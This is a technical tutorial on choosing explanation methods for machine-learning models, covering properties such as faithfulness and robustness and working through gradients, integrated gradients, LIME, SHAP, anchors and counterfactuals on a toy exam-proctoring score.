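# Choosing an explanation method for an AI model: technical constraints and the trade-offs between faithfulness, robustness, interpretability and verifiability

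## What has to be chosen, and by which properties

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of ways to show people how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Such a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an algorithm sets during training so that the function fits a collection of examples. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model turns each new input into a prediction, such as a loan application into a probability of default or an X-ray into a diagnosis. A reader can trace the path from input to prediction by hand in a small decision tree, but not in a neural network with several million parameters, even if every parameter is visible. Practitioners call such a network a black box.

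A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. A feature attribution scores each input feature's contribution to the prediction. It might show that existing debt counted heavily against the applicant and years in the present job counted slightly in favour. For an image or a text, these scores form a saliency map, which marks the parts that mattered. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed application that the model would have accepted, such as one with 4,000 euros less debt.

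Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, counted 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at just twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Most of the methods give local explanations, which explain a single prediction and are what the rejected applicant needs. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, which an auditor needs to find out whether the model relies on age across all applicants. If f is the model, x an input and e the explanation method, then e(f(x)) is a local explanation and e(f) is a global one.

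Methods also differ in what they need from the model. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method needs the model's internals or a particular architecture. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) classifies LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, as model-agnostic, and Grad-CAM, which reads the inner layers of an image network, as model-specific. All three can explain a single prediction, so that ability doesn't determine which type a method is.

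Technical constraints determine which explanation methods a team can use. They come from the data, the model's architecture, the team's access to the model and its computing budget. A hospital that buys predictions through a web interface cannot use a method that requires access to the network's internals. A payment processor that must answer within a tenth of a second has no time for thousands of extra queries per transaction. If several methods meet these constraints, the team has to decide which properties its explanations should have. The usual candidates are faithfulness, robustness, interpretability and verifiability, though researchers use all four words loosely.

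### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does. *Components and Properties of Good Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models’ Decisions*, an introductory article from the Slovak research institute KInIT, uses occlusion analysis to show how an explanation can be unfaithful. Occlusion analysis blanks out one patch of a picture at a time and records how much the prediction changes. To save time, some implementations blank out a larger area at once. If that area contains one patch that mattered and one that did not, the resulting map incorrectly marks both as important.

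Faithfulness is also called fidelity, correctness, soundness or descriptive accuracy. Some authors separate it from completeness, which is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. KInIT shows a heat map with a few bright, well-bounded areas on a picture of parrots. The map is easy to read, but it leaves out one parrot's head, which also contributed to the classification.

"What the model does" can mean the outputs it produces or the reasoning that produces them. A simple model trained to copy a black box may reproduce nearly all of its predictions but compute them differently, in which case it is faithful only to the outputs. A fidelity score given as a percentage usually measures only the agreement between outputs, which is how *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the term.

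Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system to show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with the more plausible highlights and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its answer. Better user performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Readers can't confirm faithfulness by inspection either, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Mistaking plausibility for faithfulness matters most when someone treats the explanation as a true account of the model's reasoning, as a judge might when given reasons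 for a predicted risk of reoffending.

Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible for complex models. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will diverge from that reasoning on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for judging faithfulness by degree, according to whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs.

### Input robustness and retraining stability

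An explanation has input robustness if it changes little when the input changes slightly. Nauta and colleagues call this continuity, and other authors call it stability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, applied LIME and SHAP to a linear classifier and a neural network on a synthetic dataset with two features. The explanations were fairly stable for the linear classifier, but for the neural network they varied considerably between some neighbouring points.

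Whether such variation is a fault depends on the model. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that splits on the second feature at its root. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different subtrees. Those subtrees may use entirely different features, so a faithful explanation has to change accordingly. Many tests of faithfulness nevertheless assume that similar inputs with similar outputs must have had similar reasoning. The tree violates this assumption whenever the two branches give similar predictions. *ExSum* still counts robustness as desirable because people struggle to find a general pattern in erratic behaviour. On that view, robustness helps the reader understand the model, and a team may have to give up some faithfulness to get it.

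Retraining stability is a separate property, which an explanation has if it changes little when a team retrains the model on the same data with another random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, gives the example of a credit model that uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, two strongly correlated features. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half, so the main reason a rejected applicant receives depends on the seed. In the preprint's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings.

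How stable an explanation looks also depends on how detailed a question it answers. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares explanations of neural networks that plan vehicle routes, using four copies of each network with different random seeds. The most important stop was the same across copies only about half the time. The dominant family of features was the same more often, in 95 to 99% of cases for one architecture but only about 63% for some others.

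SHAP explanations can change after a model is retrained without the method being wrong, because the retrained model is a different function and SHAP may describe each version correctly. A test of input robustness changes the input and keeps the model fixed, while a test of retraining stability retrains the model and keeps the input fixed. A method can pass one test and fail the other.

For counterfactuals, "robust" has still more meanings. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, sorts the research into work on robustness against input changes, model changes, model multiplicity and noisy execution. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) defines all four. For the loan applicant, robustness against model changes means that reducing debt by 4,000 euros will still secure the loan after the bank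 updates its model. Robustness against noisy execution means that the applicant will still get the loan after falling slightly short and reducing debt by only 3,900 euros. Robustness against model multiplicity means that the advice does not depend on which of several equally accurate models the bank chose to deploy.

### Interpretability and verifiability

The interpretability of an explanation is how readily its intended reader understands it. KInIT compares two reasons for labelling a picture "cooking". One mentions a man in an apron with a wooden cooking spoon. The other adds his grey hair, the carving on the spoon, the time on the clock and the flowers on the table, which make the relevant details harder to find. Interpretability is also commonly called understandability or readability. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, a workshop paper by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (October 2025),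 calls it intuitiveness and uses the term specifically for understandability to lay users. The restriction to lay users matters because a table of twenty coefficients may be readable to a credit analyst but useless to the applicant.

Verifiability has two senses. Krutský and colleagues define it as comparability with prior expert knowledge. For example, a radiologist can compare a saliency map with her own view of where the signs of disease lie. In the second sense, an explanation is verifiable if someone can check it against the model. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a set of claims about which parts of the input mattered, which can be tested. If the claims are correct, erasing the words with the highest scores should change the prediction, while erasing those with the lowest scores should leave it the same.

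Comparing an explanation with an expert's judgment cannot replace testing it against the model. If a saliency map highlights a corner of an X-ray that contains only the hospital's printed label, the model may be relying on the label, or the model may be sound and the map wrong. The radiologist cannot tell which by looking. She has the same problem when the map highlights the right spot, because the model may still be using the label. She learns something about the model only if she already has reason to think the map is faithful.

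### From seventeen properties to six

Nauta and colleagues give a longer list of twelve properties. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) added five from the perspective of European law. Krutský and colleagues reduced the seventeen to six so that people without technical training could use them to compare methods. They were responding to the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the practical reach of this right now depends on a timetable that runs to 2 December 2027.

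| Property in Krutský and colleagues | An explanation should be | Properties it absorbs from the longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | faithful to the model's behaviour | correctness, completeness, confidence |
| Robustness | resilient to small changes of input, and general | consistency, continuity |
| Intuitiveness | understandable to lay users | covariate complexity, compactness, composition |
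| Verifiability | comparable to prior expert knowledge | coherence |
| Actionability | able to suggest how to change the model or its output | contrastivity, controllability |
| Scalability | practical to compute for larger models | computations |

Two of the six, actionability and scalability, go beyond the properties discussed so far. The counterfactual is actionable because it shows the loan applicant what could change the decision, which a bare list of scores may not do. Scalability overlaps with the technical constraints because a hard limit on computing time rules out some methods. Within that limit, a team can still trade speed against quality.

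That accounts for twelve of the seventeen properties. Krutský and colleagues say they discarded four, but they name five. Context, the relevance to a user's needs, is covered elsewhere in their framework by the choice of audience. They consider consilience (whether to use several methods together) and counterability (whether people can object) part of the surrounding system. They drop constancy, the demand for a storable format, because a computer can store any explanation it produces. They treat coverage, the choice between local and global, as a separate question.

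The short list is easier to use but blurs some distinctions. Robustness now includes both continuity, which concerns nearby inputs, and consistency, which concerns repeated runs and equivalent models. The table's definition mentions only inputs, while the accompanying discussion also mentions random seeds. Verifiability is based on coherence, Nauta and colleagues' name for plausibility, but an expert can still compare an explanation with what she knows when the two disagree. Other groupings are possible. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) starts from robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity or fairness, so it includes fairness but not actionability.

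### Two routes to a choice

After listing the properties it wants, a team can choose an explanation method in one of two ways, depending on whether the model is already fixed. If the model is fixed, the team looks for the method with the most of those properties among the methods that the model's technical constraints permit. If the model is still open, the team can choose a method first and then choose or build a model that allows it.

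Krutský and colleagues use the example of software that watches students for signs of cheating in exams. If the software is a single neural network that goes straight from camera image to verdict, the school may have to settle for saliency maps and look for the most robust method that is faithful to the network. If the school can still choose the model, it could opt for counterfactuals and have a two-stage system built. The first stage would extract facial features, perhaps the head pose and gaze direction that *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) describes in a similar product, and the second would base its verdict on those features.

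At its extreme, the second route leads to an inherently interpretable model, whose own structure can serve as its explanation, so e and f are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against accepting that label without checking it. Researchers had regarded attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words above others, as inherently interpretable until later tests cast doubt on how faithful the weights were.

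### What kind of evidence settles which property

Input robustness is open to proof. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a bound for SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of an input, and for C-LIME, a variant of LIME. For two inputs x and x′ the explanations h(x) and h(x′) satisfy

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖, with L = ∇f_max / (2σ),

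where ∇f_max is the largest gradient of the model and σ the spread of the noise. More noise gives steadier explanations, a steeper model gives less steady ones, and the number of input features makes no difference. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, likewise derive robust explanations from locally smooth models. Retraining stability calls for measurement, since a team has to train the model several times and compare the results, though theory can show when instability is unavoidable.

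Faithfulness, too, mostly has to be measured, and the measurements are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests are proxies with different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem. Erasure tests, which check an explanation against the model, are among these proxies. Scalability is easier to assess because a proof can bound the number of computing steps and the running time can be measured.

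Interpretability has to be tested with people. Automated proxies such as the length of an explanation are easy to compute, but they are weak evidence until a study has confirmed that shorter explanations of that kind are easier to understand. Nauta and colleagues found that only one in five of the papers that introduced a method evaluated it with users, and one in three offered nothing beyond hand-picked examples. Verifiability in the expert's sense has to be tested with experts. Actionability can be tested partly by computer. Running the model on the changed loan application shows whether the refusal turns into an approval, but only the applicant can tell whether paying off 4,000 euros was possible. Finding out which of these properties engineers look for when they pick a method, and which ones a regulator will insist on, requires observing what they do.

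## How the main explanation methods work

A model with two inputs is small enough to work every method through by hand. Take the two-stage exam software that Krutský and colleagues imagine, and suppose that its first stage passes two signals to the second: x₁, how far the student has turned away from the screen, and x₂, how clearly the microphone picks up a second voice. Both run from 0 to 1. The second stage adds them and caps the sum at 1:

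f(x) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The software raises an alarm when this score reaches 0.5. One student has both signals at full strength, so the input is (1, 1) and the score is 1. The baseline, which stands for "nothing suspicious", is (0, 0) and has a score of 0.

Occlusion analysis, described above for pictures, measures a feature's contribution by resetting the feature to its baseline and recording the drop in the score. Without the voice the score is f(1, 0) = 1, and without the turned face it is f(0, 1) = 1. The score stays at 1 because either signal is enough by itself, so both get a contribution of 0, even though removing them together lowers the score to 0. On this example, the methods differ mainly in how they handle this redundancy.

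### Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

The gradient of a model is the list of its slopes at one input: how fast the score rises as each feature increases slightly. For an image network with a score S_c for each class c, the input-gradient map is

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

Training a network already requires gradients, so one backward pass through the layers yields the whole map. The formula has no free settings, but *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes how much the picture depends on the way a programmer chooses to draw the numbers. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless the programmer caps them (at the 99th percentile, for example), the map can come out almost entirely black. Plotting absolute values instead of signed ones gave clearer maps for photographs. Some methods also multiply the map by the image, which sharpens the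 map, but if the software encodes black as 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted.

The score has a slope of 1 for each of the two signals while their sum is below 1. At (1, 1) the score has reached its cap, so the gradient is (0, 0). These slopes are correct, since a slightly quieter voice would leave the score at 1, but they misleadingly imply that neither signal contributed to it. Researchers call this problem saturation. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate it with a one-feature network that flattens in the same way. They require that if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and get different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score, a rule that plain gradients break.

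Gradient maps of photographs are also noisy, with bright pixels scattered around in no apparent pattern. Smilkov and colleagues followed the gradient of one pixel between two images that a person cannot tell apart, both correctly classified, and saw it fluctuate strongly along the way. SmoothGrad is their remedy. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient map of each copy and averages the maps:

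M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

The user chooses the number of copies n and the spread of the noise σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye, on a random sample of 200 images, because nobody knows what the correct map is. Their comparison therefore supports SmoothGrad's plausibility, but it doesn't show whether the scattered pixels were noise or an accurate picture of what the network used.

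For the two signals, a noisy copy has a non-zero gradient only if the noise pushes the sum below 1. Each feature's expected score is the probability of that event, Φ(−1/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.0002 for σ = 0.2, 0.08 for σ = 0.5 and 0.24 for σ = 1. At the recommended noise level, 50 copies will therefore almost always give exactly (0, 0) again. More noise moves more copies off the flat part, but because the input sits at the corner of the permitted range, at least three quarters of the copies fall outside that range whatever σ is. Noise can also push pixels out of range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range copies and measures a share of up to 12.6%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps every noisy copy within the valid range.

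Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with saturation directly. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, adds up the gradients on the way and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Both signals rise together from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the score reaches its cap halfway. The slope of the score with respect to each signal is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5). The two numbers add up to the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients on every differentiable model.

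In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to approximate the integral within 5%, and they advise checking completeness afterwards. In this example, 20 steps give each signal 0.45 if the software follows the usual convention of setting the slope to 0 exactly at the kink. The check would then show that a tenth of the score is unaccounted for. With 300 steps, each signal gets 0.497.

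The choice of baseline matters more. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and an all-zero vector for text, and want the model's score at the baseline to be near zero. If the school took (0.5, 0.5), a mildly restless student, as its baseline, the score would already be 1 at the start of the path and both signals would get 0. This attribution and the earlier one are each correct for their own baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight-line path by arguing that it is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four sets of axioms that do uniquely identify the method within a class of attribution methods.

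### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on a layer inside an image network instead of on the pixels. A convolutional network, the type it was made for, turns a picture into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. If A^k is the k-th map and Z the number of its cells, Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over the cells to get a weight for the map, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part:

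α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij, map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The program then enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The main setting to choose is the layer, usually the last convolutional one. Its grid may have only 7 by 7 cells, so Grad-CAM can mark regions but not single pixels.

Grad-CAM cannot be applied to f itself, because f takes two numbers as input and has no feature maps. But it could explain the image network that produces x₁, by showing which part of the video frame made the face look turned away. The map depends on which output the programmer chooses to explain. If she chooses x₁, the map may highlight the region around the head. If she chooses the final score f, the map is blank, because the gradient passes through the capped sum, where the slope is 0.

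Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't use gradients. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. With a_i for the activity of neuron i, w_ij for the weight of its connection to neuron j and R for relevance, the basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) R_j

The user can choose among variants of this rule, which differ in how they treat negative contributions and near-zero denominators. DeepLIFT, a closely related method, measures each activity as a difference from its value at a reference input. Lundberg and Lee (2017) state in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with all the reference activities set to zero.

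Because the rule uses the network's connections, two networks that compute the same function can get different explanations. For example, a programmer can write the proctoring score as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) the hidden neuron is inactive, so the whole score comes from the constant 1 and the rule assigns nothing to the signals. She can also write the score as s − ReLU(s − 1), with s = x₁ + x₂. Two hidden neurons are then active, with shares of 2 and −1, and the basic rule gives each signal 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues object to relevance propagation and DeepLIFT on this ground, using their own two-feature counterexample. The difference is a defect if the team wants to explain the model's outputs, since both networks produce the same ones, but explanations of the internal computation can reasonably differ.

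### LIME: a weighted straight-line fit

With LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, propose to imitate the model around one input with a simpler model g and to present g as the explanation. The program goes through four steps:

1. It describes the input with on/off features that a person can understand, such as the presence of a word or of a patch of similar pixels.
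2. It switches random features off and queries the model on each altered input z.
3. It weights each altered input by its closeness to the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted results and reports the coefficients.

In symbols, LIME picks the g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is a distance, σ is the kernel width, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to limit the number of features in the explanation. The user chooses all of these, along with the number of samples and the on/off features. The choice of on/off features limits what LIME can find. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as retro. Switching patches on and off cannot show the role of the tone.

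Two on/off signals allow four inputs. The student's own input, (1, 1), has weight 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have weight q = exp(−1/σ²), and (0, 0) has weight q². The model scores (0, 0) as 0 and the other three as 1. If LIME samples the four inputs equally often and includes an intercept, the best linear fit gives each signal a coefficient of q/(1 + q). This is 0.02 for σ = 0.5, 0.27 for σ = 1 and 0.44 for σ = 2, and it approaches 0.5 as the kernel width σ grows. LIME therefore agrees with occlusion when the kernel is narrow and with integrated gradients when it is wide. The linear model also need not reproduce the score it explains. At σ = 1, it predicts 1.07 for the student, above the cap of 1.

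Real datasets show the same dependence. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on a small wine dataset and found that every coefficient drops to zero at a width of 0.1. The most local setting therefore gives no explanation, which is a problem for a method meant to give local ones. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove that the coefficients vanish at very small widths and settle at fixed values at very large ones. In between, a coefficient can change sign, so a feature counts for a prediction at one width and against it at another. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and consider the default acceptable because it grows with the square root of the number of features.

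For tables of numbers, the default version of LIME has another free setting, the number of bins into which it cuts each feature's range. The default is four, and the on/off feature becomes "debt lies in the same bin as this applicant's". Two applicants who fall into the same bins on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but two very similar applicants on either side of a boundary may get quite different ones. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this may be a reason for the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured. They also tried the method on a linear model with ten features and data spread evenly between −10 and 10. For an input near the middle of the range, changing the number of bins from four to five sent all the coefficients to nearly zero, although the model was the same. This happened because the middle bin's average matched the average of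 the other bins, so there was no difference to report. However, they prove that for a linear model LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and that features the model does not use get a score of zero.

C-LIME, a variant without bins, adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits an ordinary linear model to the results. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that, with enough samples, it gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad with the same noise. For the student at (1, 1) with σ = 0.2, C-LIME therefore gives 0.0002, as SmoothGrad does. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned of this problem, since nothing guarantees that LIME samples beyond the flat part of the model.

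### Shapley values and the meaning of "absent"

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. In an explanation the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Let F be the set of all features and v(S) the model's score when only the features in the set S are known. Feature i then receives

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

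where S runs over all sets that do not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders of joining in which exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is thus the average change a feature makes on joining, over all orders.

The two signals can be added in two orders. If the turned face comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and the voice adds nothing. If the voice comes first, it is credited with the whole increase instead. Averaging over both orders gives each signal 0.5.

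That result matches integrated gradients only because the two signals are equally strong. For a student with a half-audible voice, at (1, 0.5), integrated gradients gives (0.67, 0.33) and the Shapley values are (0.75, 0.25). Both pairs add up to 1. The two methods differ more on the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Integrated gradients assigns everything to x₁, because it is the smaller value and determines the output, while the Shapley values split the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

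Lundberg and Lee built the method they call SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on a uniqueness theorem. Among all explanations that write a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- The scores add up to the prediction.
- A feature missing from the input gets 0.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

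The theorem assumes that v is already given, however, and most models cannot compute a score with half of their inputs missing. Someone has to define what "absent" means. An early approach trained a separate model for every set of features. Current methods keep one model and fill in the absent features, and they do it in different ways:

- Baseline Shapley values use a fixed reference input, as the calculation above did.
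- Marginal Shapley values draw the absent features at random from the data, ignoring the values of the known ones.
- Conditional Shapley values draw them from cases that match the known features.
- An interventional version, which *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists, draws them from a causal model in which someone has set the known features by hand.

The choice of version changes the values each input receives. Suppose that in past recordings each signal was either 0 or 1, that each was on in one recording in ten, and that they occurred independently. The average score is then 0.19, which replaces 0 as the baseline. Each signal's marginal value is 0.405, and the two values add up to the difference between 0.19 and 1. Now suppose there is a third input, a noise meter that comes on exactly when there is a second voice, and that the model ignores it. Its marginal value is 0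 because it doesn't affect the score. In the conditional version, knowing that the meter is on is enough to know that there is a second voice and that the score is 1. The meter is therefore as informative as either signal, and all three inputs get 0.27. In the interventional version the meter gets 0 again, because switching it on by hand doesn't produce a second voice.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows the same effect in a linear model, where an unused feature gets as high a conditional value as the feature it correlates with. For an auditor who wants to know whether the model reads the noise meter, 0.27 is the wrong answer. But computing marginal values requires running the model on impossible combinations, such as a voice with a silent meter, where its behaviour may be arbitrary. Conditional values avoid such inputs but require the distribution of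 the absent features given the known ones, which is usually unknown. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates them with large networks pre-trained on tables. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, then simplify the computation by assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal one. A reader therefore can't tell from the name SHAP alone which of the two numbers she has.

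The exact formula uses every possible set of features, and 20 features form more than a million sets. Some models, such as decision trees, allow a faster exact calculation. Otherwise, a program can add the features in several random orders and average each feature's contribution. A single random order for the two signals gives scores of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and with ten orders each score would typically differ from the exact value of 0.5 by about 0.16. The number of sampled orders is therefore another setting to choose, and two runs on the same input can give different scores.

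Kernel SHAP estimates all the values together by a weighted linear fit, as LIME does, but replaces LIME's kernel with one that the theory prescribes. An altered input with s of its M features present gets the weight

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The weight is infinite for s = 0 and s = M, which forces the fit through the baseline and through the input being explained. For the two signals the coefficients must then add up to exactly 1, the two remaining inputs count equally, and the result is 0.5 each with no width to choose. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats Kernel SHAP as one case of a general scheme that approximates a model locally by a simple function.

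### Anchors and counterfactuals

Feature scores leave the reader to work out what would have been enough for the decision, or what would have changed it. Anchors address the first of these. As Garreau and von Luxburg note, the researchers who created LIME later proposed anchors as if-then rules based on the same kind of perturbed input. A rule A is an anchor for input x if the model almost always decides as it did for x whenever the rule holds:

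P(decision for z = decision for x | z satisfies A) ≥ τ

The program starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time. It queries the model on random inputs that satisfy each candidate rule until it can establish, at a set confidence level, that the rule's precision (the probability on the left) is at least τ. Among the rules that qualify, it selects the one with the widest coverage, the share of all inputs to which the rule applies. The user chooses τ, the confidence level and the distribution of the random inputs.

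If both signals are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the software raises the alarm for 87.5% of all inputs, so with a τ of 0.85 the method would accept the empty rule, which explains nothing. The rule "x₁ is at least 0.25" has a precision of 96% and covers three quarters of the inputs, while "x₁ is at least 0.5" has a precision of 100% and covers half. The same thresholds on x₂ give the same results. An anchor for this student therefore mentions only one signal, picked by chance because the other would do equally well.

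Counterfactuals address the second. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, trace the standard objective of a counterfactual search to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who published it in 2017. For a desired outcome t, the search picks the input c that minimises

ℓ(f(c), t) + λ h(c)

where ℓ measures how far the model's output is from t, h measures how far c is from the original input, and λ sets the balance between them. If the model has usable gradients, gradient descent can do the minimising: it starts at some input and takes repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the sum.

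For the student, let the target be a score of 0, with squared differences for both ℓ and h. At λ = 0.5 the minimum is (0.2, 0.2), which has a score of 0.4 and doesn't trigger the alarm. At λ = 0.1 it is about (0.05, 0.05), a much larger change than necessary. As λ rises towards 2/3, the solution approaches (0.25, 0.25), the nearest point on the alarm threshold. Above 2/3 the distance term outweighs the score term, and the search returns the original (1, 1), which is not a counterfactual. Gradient descent that starts at (1, 1) never moves, because both terms have zero slope there. The team can start from another point or use a search without gradients, such as Growing Spheres, which samples at a gradually increasing radius.

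Every counterfactual for this student changes both signals, because the score stays at 1 as long as either signal does. Occluding either signal alone did not change the score, and the counterfactual shows that both must fall to turn off the alarm.

Later methods add terms to the objective. A sparsity term penalises the number of changed features to keep the advice short, though in this example at least two must change. Plausibility terms keep the result close to real cases, for example by penalising its distance from observed inputs that got the desired decision. If students in the training recordings either face the screen or turn completely away, (0.25, 0.25) matches none of them, and a plausible counterfactual would be closer to (0, 0). A diversity term makes the program return several different solutions. On the threshold, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) both qualify, and they are exactly as near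 as (0.25, 0.25) if h adds up absolute changes instead of squared ones. The team can also freeze features that the person cannot change. If the voice belongs to a neighbour whom the student cannot silence, x₂ is frozen at 1 and no counterfactual exists.

Altmeyer and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation is faithful by construction, because the search for it queries the model itself rather than a surrogate model. This guarantee applies only to the single alternative input that the search finds, and the explanation does not rank the features.

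### Examples and concepts

Example-based explanations show the user other cases, such as training examples that resemble the input and got the same prediction, or a representative selection that conveys how the model treats different kinds of input. The free settings are the measure of similarity and the number of cases. For the student at (1, 1), the software might show three earlier recordings with a turned face and a second voice, and the examiner would have to work out what they have in common. Concept-based explanations score ideas that a person would name, such as "looking down at a phone", instead of pixels. One common method collects pictures with and without the concept, trains a linear classifier to separate them by the activity of an inner layer, and takes the direction v that points towards the concept. The slope of the class score along v measures how sensitive the model is to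 the concept at that input. The user has to choose the pictures and the layer. Because the measure is a slope, it would be 0 for the capped proctoring score.

### Why the answers differ

The results for the student at (1, 1) contradict each other only if every method claims to measure the same thing.

| Question about the model | Method | Answer for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Would a slight change in a signal change the score? | Input gradient | No: (0, 0) |
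| Would the score fall if one signal were missing? | Occlusion | No: (0, 0) |
| What does each signal add as both rise together from the baseline? | Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) |
| What does each signal add on average, over all orders of joining? | Baseline Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Which straight-line formula best fits the model around the input? | LIME | Between 0 and 0.5 each, depending on the width |
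| What is enough to raise the alarm? | Anchor | Either signal at 0.5 |
| What would have to be different for the alarm to stay silent? | Counterfactual | Both signals, to just below (0.25, 0.25) |

Every row of the table is true of f = min(1, x₁ + x₂). Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, recommend choosing a method by the question that users ask. A team that included Liao collected more than 50 such questions from interviews with 20 designers and sorted them into nine categories. In their scheme, a "why" question calls for feature importance, and a "how to be that" question, meaning how to get a different prediction, calls for a counterfactual. This separates the last row of the table from the rest, but "why" is too broad to distinguish among the others. A gradient of (0, 0) and Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5) are both feature importances, yet a student who asked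 why the alarm went off would draw opposite conclusions from them.

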